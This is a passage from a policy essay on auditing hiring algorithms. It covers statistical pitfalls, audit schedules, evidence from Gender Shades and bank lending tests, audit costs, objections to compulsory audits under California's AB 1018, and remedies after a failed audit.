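Ceross and Zhu warn that such comparisons can still mislead. Suppose the old version passes 50% of qualified people in both groups, and the new one passes 50% in one group and 55% in the other. The gap has grown by 5 points, but audits of 2,000 people in the first group and 500 in the second would on average report growth of only about 3 points. Chance makes the old version's equal rates look about 2 points apart on average, and the auditor subtracts this apparent gap from the new one. Averaging ten such audits makes the estimate steadier but does not remove the error.

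The method of calculating the margin of error also matters. In 2,000 simulated audits, Ceross and Zhu compared two common methods on identical data. Switching methods raised the number of correct firm conclusions from 78 to 376, but also the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. Thirteen of the wrong conclusions were that an update had reduced a disparity when it hadn't. A company would prefer the method that gives more answers, so the auditor should choose the method, and the size of change that counts, before seeing the data. The auditor should also publish each group's rates for both versions, because a gap can narrow just because the better-off group now does worse.

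### What pooling employers can and can't detect

If ten similar employers use the same software and each gets 30 women applicants a quarter, together they reach 385 in about four months. Pooling their data therefore helps detect a change that affects all of them, such as a new version of a shared model.

Pooling can hide opposite gaps in different jobs, and it also makes a change at one employer hard to detect. Suppose one of the ten employers raises its cut-off and its selection rate for women falls from 50% to 40%. The pooled rate falls only from 50% to 49%, and detecting that drop would take about 39,000 people in each group, or more than 30 years of applications.

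A vendor could pool its clients' data to check each version of its software, provided the clients use that version for similar jobs. Each employer would still need its own checks of its cut-offs and of how recruiters use the scores. Even a small employer can repeat a test with altered scores every year, because the auditor can reuse old files however few people apply.

### Yearly, triggered or continuous?

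| | Fixed yearly audit | Audit after defined changes | Continuous monitoring with outside spot checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Predictable, but the same in a year when nothing changes | Low for stable software, high if every update needs an audit | High to set up, then low for each further month |
| Delay in detection | Six months on average before the next audit begins, and up to a year | Almost none for a reported change, unlimited for a gradual one | As long as it takes for enough people to apply |
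| Ease of evasion | A company can update just after the audit or reuse old data | A company can call a change minor or fail to report it | A company controls the records between spot checks |

A triggered audit is the quickest way to catch a faulty update, because the auditor can test the new version before anyone uses it. But it would probably have missed what happened in Barcelona, because there was no known event to trigger it. It would also miss recruiters who gradually stop reading low-scoring applications.

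Companies could also avoid triggering an audit by dividing a big change into small ones. Suppose the law requires an audit when an update changes the pass-or-fail result for more than 5% of a fixed set of test applications. A vendor could release ten updates that each change 2% and end up with a model that gives different results for up to 20% of the test applications. The law should therefore require each version to be compared with the last one an auditor examined. Forbidding updates between audits would be simpler, but it would stop vendors from fixing faults. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026), a theoretical paper, likewise criticises an earlier proposal that in effect ruled out meaningful updates during an audit, and looks for updates that an auditor could safely allow.

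Other sensible triggers for a repeat audit are a new cut-off, a new type of job, a marked change in who applies, and a rise in the share of applications that nobody opens. An employer can notice the last two only if it keeps monitoring its records.

Galdón-Clavell wants employers to do this monitoring continuously, in addition to having periodic independent audits. She has a commercial interest in the idea, because her firm, Eticas, carries out audits and she suggests that outside evaluators could help with the monitoring. But the Barcelona figures support her, because yearly counts revealed a trend that a single audit could not have shown. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, starting in December 2027 for hiring tools. As she notes, much of the information needed, such as who reached the shortlist, is in the employer's records, so the provider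 can't do this alone.

Outside spot checks make the monitoring harder to fake, though they don't catch everything. If a company falsifies three months of records in a year, an inspector who checks two months at random has a 45% chance of picking at least one false month. Checking four months raises the chance to 75%.

A reasonable rule would combine the three. The vendor would run a fixed set of test applications through every new version and report large changes to an outside auditor before release. The employer would count unopened files and calculate selection rates every month. The outside auditor would check a random sample of those records and repeat the altered-score test at least once a year, with an extra test about six months after recruiters start using the software. If an employer has few applicants, the auditor would combine selection figures across years for as long as the software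 and cut-off stayed the same, and report the smallest change she could detect from the total.

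## Do compulsory audits change what companies do, and are they worth their cost?

Companies change their systems when an outsider examines those systems and can act on the result. The best evidence comes from American banks, which test their lending models for discrimination mainly because government examiners inspect that work. There is much less evidence that an audit changes anything when the company hires the auditor and a bad result has no consequences. An audit can cost from $2,000 to $500,000 or more, and whether one is worth the cost depends on what the auditor does and what happens afterwards.

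### Vendors named in a public test

In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, a test of software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guessed people's sex from photographs. All three products made the most mistakes on women with darker skin. The researchers warned the companies privately about seven weeks before naming them publicly. Verma and colleagues cite the study as an outside audit that led to fairer systems.

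Raji and Buolamwini tested the products again that August, in follow-up work that Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, cite as evidence of meaningful improvement. They also tested two companies that Gender Shades had not named. The table gives the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between the groups that each product got wrong most and least often:

| Company | Named in 2018? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
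|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. But all three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months, and two referred to the audit when they did.

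The improvement may have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon's and Microsoft's smallest gaps were in guessing sex, the task outsiders had publicly tested, and suggests that companies may fix only what auditors check. If a law requires audits by race and sex at the median score, employers have little reason to check age or who gets into the top 20.

### Which audits had consequences

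Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and reviewed work by journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. They looked for documented effects such as fines, court rulings and redesigned products. They defined effects broadly enough to include media coverage, but still called concrete changes to products, company policy or regulation "fairly uncommon".

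Journalists' audits had the most impact. Their reporting contributed, for example, to a settlement in which the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements. Campaigners and their lawyers also succeeded, often in court. The American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against algorithm-determined welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho.

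The effects of the consultancies' audits were mostly unclear. HireVue, for instance, announced changes after an audit it had commissioned, including an end to facial analysis, but by then a privacy group had already complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

This comparison is biased in favor of journalists, who choose systems where they expect to find a scandal and then publish what they find, whereas a consultancy's client may fix a fault without telling anyone. Still, an auditor that a company hires to meet a legal duty works under conditions much more like a consultancy's than a newspaper's. Birhane and colleagues found that audits had more effect when they named a specific target and made specific demands. The researchers want policymakers to attach more serious consequences to audit results.

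Later writers have added examples but no comparable count. Verma and colleagues mention audits that revealed the discriminatory effect of a Dutch algorithm for checking student grants. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) interprets the survey more optimistically, stating that audits outside academia often lead to significant sanctions. Its example is the £12.7 million fine that Britain's Information Commissioner's Office imposed on TikTok for misusing children's data, but a hired auditor cannot impose fines.

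### Why banks test their lending models

US law has banned discrimination in lending for about 50 years, and banks have used scoring systems for most of that time. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about how banks check those systems.

Every bank in the study had a team for this work. The team usually starts by rating each model's risk, which is higher the more directly the model affects customers. It then reviews the model's inputs and removes race, sex and close proxies for them. For the riskiest models, it also compares results across groups. If it finds a disparity, it looks for a less discriminatory model that performs about as well. Most banks do this by removing one input at a time and retraining. A few build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those within 1% or 2%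 of the best performance.

Participants said they did this work because of regulators. One bank lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". The lawyer also said the bank searched for fairer models more to avoid an unpleasant examination than out of fear of lawsuits. A participant familiar with insurance had not seen regular bias testing there and thought insurers would do it only if the law required it.

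The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and other financial regulators can send examiners into a bank without any complaint or suspicion. The examiners can tell the bank to correct a weakness, and the regulator can begin formal enforcement if the bank doesn't. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, by contrast, almost always waits for a worker or applicant to complain.

Examinations have not made banks eager to change their models. The business side decides whether to adopt a fairer model, and an executive may reject one and accept the legal risk. One participant described modellers whose model scored 0.50 on a common measure of how well it separates people who repay from people who default. They would reject an alternative that scored 0.49, a drop of 2%. The same participant complained that firms let models deteriorate by 2.5% or even 5% before retraining them.

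Some banks put more effort into documenting justifications for a disparity than into reducing it. One bank often skipped statistical tests for models that used ordinary credit data, because its lawyer saw little value in the tests. Another participant said firms tested mainly for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that. Many banks also withheld test results from the people who built the models, because they feared that using data on race during development would itself break the law. An engineer recalled that the builders "would just be told to change the model", without knowing how.

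These are interviews, mostly with people whose job is compliance, so they can't show how much fairer lending became. Black and colleagues didn't interview anyone from smaller banks. But the participants had no obvious reason to say their employers acted mainly out of fear of an examiner, so that part of the study is persuasive.

The banks' own staff do the testing, so the study is better evidence for outside inspection than for hired auditors. TechNet (2025), an industry association, wants audits removed from AB 1018, California's pending bill on automated decisions, arguing that companies are "fully capable of self-assessments". The study partly supports that claim, since banks can assess themselves, but they do so because an examiner may ask to see the work. For the same reason, a voluntary scheme is unlikely to reach employers who would rather not know what an audit would find, even though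 Deb (2026), writing for the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor, praised California's voluntary framework as "flexible, market-based".

### The federal retreat since 2025

An examiner's influence can disappear when the government changes. The CFPB first said in a memo that it would not pursue bias cases on statistical evidence alone. An executive order in April 2025 then suggested that liability for disparate impact was unconstitutional, and the CFPB later removed disparate impact from its main lending regulation. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the underlying statute as covering disparate impact, so banks still face some legal risk.

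In employment, the Justice Department's opinion and the EEOC's plans to rescind its guidelines are a similar retreat. Burrows argues that this retreat weakens one of the few legal incentives to check whether hiring software works at all. She led the EEOC until 2025 and is defending her own approach, but the banks' account of their motives supports her argument. If the banks described those motives accurately, they should now be testing less. Black and colleagues did their interviews before the CFPB changed its regulation, so the interviews can't show whether testing has declined.

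This is an argument for audits that a state or city requires and publishes, because they would continue even if a new administration told federal examiners to stop looking.

### What audits cost

Few auditors publish prices. AI AuditsUSA does, in *Transparent flat-fee pricing*, but the firm is little known and its prices may not be typical. A listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's software shop, quotes what larger firms charge for fairness audits, but the seller competes with them and has a reason to make them look expensive. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) describes an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca and cites a cost estimate for certification under the EU's AI Act.

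| Audit | Price or effort |
|---|---|
| New York bias audit of one tool (AI AuditsUSA) | $1,950 a year |
| New York bias audit of two or three tools (AI AuditsUSA) | $3,950 a year |
| EU certification of one system (European Commission estimate) | €16,800 to €23,000 on average |
| Fairness audit by an actuarial firm (AWS Marketplace) | $100,000 to $400,000 |
| Fairness audit by a Big Four accounting firm (AWS Marketplace) | $150,000 to more than $500,000 |
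| AstraZeneca's audit of its AI governance | 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work |

At an assumed $75 an hour, the 2,000 hours for AstraZeneca's audit would cost $150,000. The audit did not include technical tests of any model, so even an expensive audit may not examine the software.

Measuring reliance need not be expensive. If two recruiters each read 100 rejected applications without scores, and recruiters then judge 200 borderline files with altered scores, the 400 readings take about 33 hours at five minutes each. With recruiters at $50 an hour and two weeks of an auditor's time at $150 an hour, the total is about $14,000. That is 35 cents per applicant for a chain that scores 40,000 people a year, and $35 per applicant for an employer that scores 400.

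Whether an audit is worth 35 cents per applicant depends on how often audits lead to corrections, which none of these studies measured for hiring. A large employer can't reasonably call 35 cents per applicant prohibitive, but that objection is much stronger at $35.

### Objections to making audits compulsory

CalChamber (2025), California's chamber of commerce, wanted AB 1018 to exempt businesses with 100 employees or fewer. Small employers need relief, but headcount is a poor way to decide who gets it, because a company with 90 employees can advertise a remote job and score thousands of people. A better test would be how many people an employer scores in a year. Shea Brown, the head of BABL AI, told CFO, a magazine for finance executives, that small companies should make the vendor responsible for the audit because they have too little data of their own. The vendor could test the model once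 for all its clients, and the small employer would still keep automatic logs of how recruiters use it.

The Chamber also opposed AB 1405, the law on registering auditors, because the field lacks objective standards. Its witness warned that a register without such standards would encourage audits of questionable quality, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), a machine-written summary of the hearing. Staff at the auditing firm BABL AI also acknowledge the lack of standards in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), and propose audits against fixed criteria, modelled on financial auditing.

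Lawmakers can require some audits before a complete standard exists, because auditors can already measure selection rates and count unopened files. Even a modest official step can help. After the CFPB published a paper on estimating borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses, many banks adopted the method. Several participants also wanted the regulator to set a figure for how much loss of performance is acceptable. Others had used the lack of detailed rules to try better methods, so it makes sense to specify what auditors must measure but let companies choose how to correct a problem.

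A standard can also create false confidence. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-interpretation software, describes how auditors can arguably comply with a standard without achieving what its creators intended. The resulting report lends credibility to a system that may not deserve it, a problem critics call audit washing. New York's audit with randomly generated scores is an extreme example. Lawmakers can make an empty audit less useful to companies by giving them no legal protection for having one and by requiring auditors to state prominently what they didn't test, though some readers will overlook that statement.

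Employers might instead drop the software and go back to managers' judgement, leaving no scores to audit. This objection is harder to answer, because people deciding without the software may be more biased than it was. California's courts told the state senate that they could lose all their pretrial risk tools under AB 1018, since the universities and non-profits that develop such tools have little financial reason to comply. In the mid-Atlantic city, most bail judges did worse than the algorithm whose advice they overrode.

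Lawmakers could answer this by requiring large employers to report selection rates for all their hiring, whether or not they use software. Burrows points out that disparate-impact law already covers ordinary requirements such as height, weight and degrees. An employer that gave up its software would still have to reveal unequal results, but it would save the cost of the audit, so employers would probably stop using some good tools.

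A company that tests its system may produce evidence that plaintiffs can use against it. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate could increase a firm's legal risk. Courtney Stieber, a lawyer at Seyfarth Shaw, told the publication CFO that employers deliberately avoid collecting data on applicants' race, sex and other protected traits. An employer that tests for bias and finds an impact ratio of 0.6 can therefore end up worse off than one that doesn't test.

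Compulsory audits remove much of this unfairness, because careless employers have to check their systems too. Courts could also give companies credit for correcting problems promptly, much as Connecticut's law lets them consider anti-bias testing. Immunity would go too far, because rejected applicants would then have no remedy for discrimination that the employer itself had documented.

### Other ways to find the same problems

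| Approach | Who bears the burden | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits with compulsory disclosure | The applicant who sues, then both sides | One company's data, emails and instructions to staff | Every company that nobody sues |
| Testing by the regulator | Taxpayers, and company staff who answer questions | Anything the examiner has the power and skill to ask for | Companies the regulator doesn't choose |
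| A duty to justify the tool | The vendor and employer | Whether the score predicts good work, and what alternatives the company tried | How recruiters use the score |
| An audit duty for every scored decision | Every deployer, and its vendor | Problems at companies that say their people decide | Decisions made without a score |

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal records that it would not give an auditor. But lawsuits are slow, as *Mobley v. Workday* shows, and the banks in the study worried less about them than about examinations.

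Bank examiners can do nearly everything a private auditor can, and they don't depend on the company for future work. Their findings usually stay confidential, which encourages banks to speak frankly but prevents the public from judging either the bank or the examiner. New York's weak checks of published audits show that regulators also need the skill to examine what they oversee.

A duty to justify the tool puts the burden on the company that chose it. In 2021 the EEOC used this principle to secure relief for women whom a trucking company had rejected based on a physical test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already worked successfully as drivers. But banks' justification memos show how such a duty can become a writing exercise. An independent auditor could check the evidence behind the memo, so the duty works better when combined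 with an audit than when it replaces one.

### Covering every scored decision

AB 1018 would apply to software that is designed or used "to assist or replace" human judgement in important decisions. That wording would cover both the reading chain and the sorting chain, so neither could avoid an audit by claiming that its recruiters make the decisions.

Opponents' best argument is cost. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) collected estimates from public agencies. The University of California's health system expected to spend $42 million initially and $24 million a year afterward. Local agencies' costs could reach hundreds of millions of dollars a year. CalChamber (2025) used the committee's analysis in a campaign against the bill and predicted that businesses would pay billions.

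These figures cover notices, appeals, staff training and new computer systems as well as audits, and they come from agencies that would have to do the work. Still, a broad definition brings in a lot of software. The State Water Board feared that the definition would cover Excel workbooks, although the bill excludes calculators and databases.

California's privacy agency narrowed its rules on automated decisions so that they no longer covered technology used to "substantially facilitate" human decisions, as Reed and Favagehi of the law firm Paul Hastings explain. National Law Review's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reports that the projected cost of those rules fell by 83%. Only part of that fall reflects the narrower coverage, because the agency also dropped rules on behavioural advertising and some duties to check tools for error and discrimination.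 The final projection for the whole package, which includes cybersecurity audits, was $4.8 billion over ten years, down from $10 billion, according to IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules*.

Even under broad coverage, people would still dispute which software counts. California's prisons department told the Senate committee that it used no platforms it considered automated decision systems. It then listed several risk assessment tools, including COMPAS, a well-known commercial one, and admitted that its costs could be significant if the bill applied to them. But a regulator can determine what a program produces by examining it, which is much easier than establishing how closely hundreds of staff follow a score.

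The sensible compromise is to cover every scored decision but require a full audit of only some. Every employer would list its tools, log which applications its recruiters opened and count selection rates. The full audit would apply above a certain number of scored applicants, or where the counts revealed a problem. Banks already sort their models by risk in a similar way. The law should base the sorting on facts that an inspector can check, such as the type of decision and the number of people scored. Otherwise a company could lower its risk rating by saying that people decide, and so regain the exemption that broad coverage had removed.

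The reading chain would pay for some checks that it doesn't need. In return, it could prove that its recruiters make up their own minds, and the sorting chain could no longer make the same claim unchecked. Auditors would still measure reliance, but a company could no longer keep them out by falsely claiming that its recruiters don't rely on the scores.

### What should follow a bad result

Publicizing an audit's findings may not be enough to change what a company does. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts a 1980s audit which revealed that American Airlines' booking system listed the company's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president defended the practice to Congress, saying it was the reason the airline had built the system. Regulators eventually had to write rules against it.

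Bank executives who reject a fairer model are making a similar calculation, so a bad audit has to make leaving the problem alone more expensive than fixing it. For a hiring tool, that would mean:

- The employer gets a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to show that the score predicts performance in the job where the auditor found the gap.
- If it can't, it must change the model, the cut-off or the way recruiters use the score. The regulator should require it to accept at least as much loss of accuracy as it already tolerates between updates.
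- It stops using the score for that job until an auditor has tested the correction. The new test should include groups and jobs that were not in the first one, so that the company can't fix only the published figure.
- People read the recently rejected applications again, without the scores, and the employer invites suitable applicants to apply for current vacancies.
- Fines for ignoring the result rise with the number of people scored, so that a large employer can't treat them as a small fee.

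A company may also fail the test of reliance even though its selection rates look acceptable. It should then have to correct what it has told applicants and regulators about who makes its decisions, and lose any exemption that depended on those statements.
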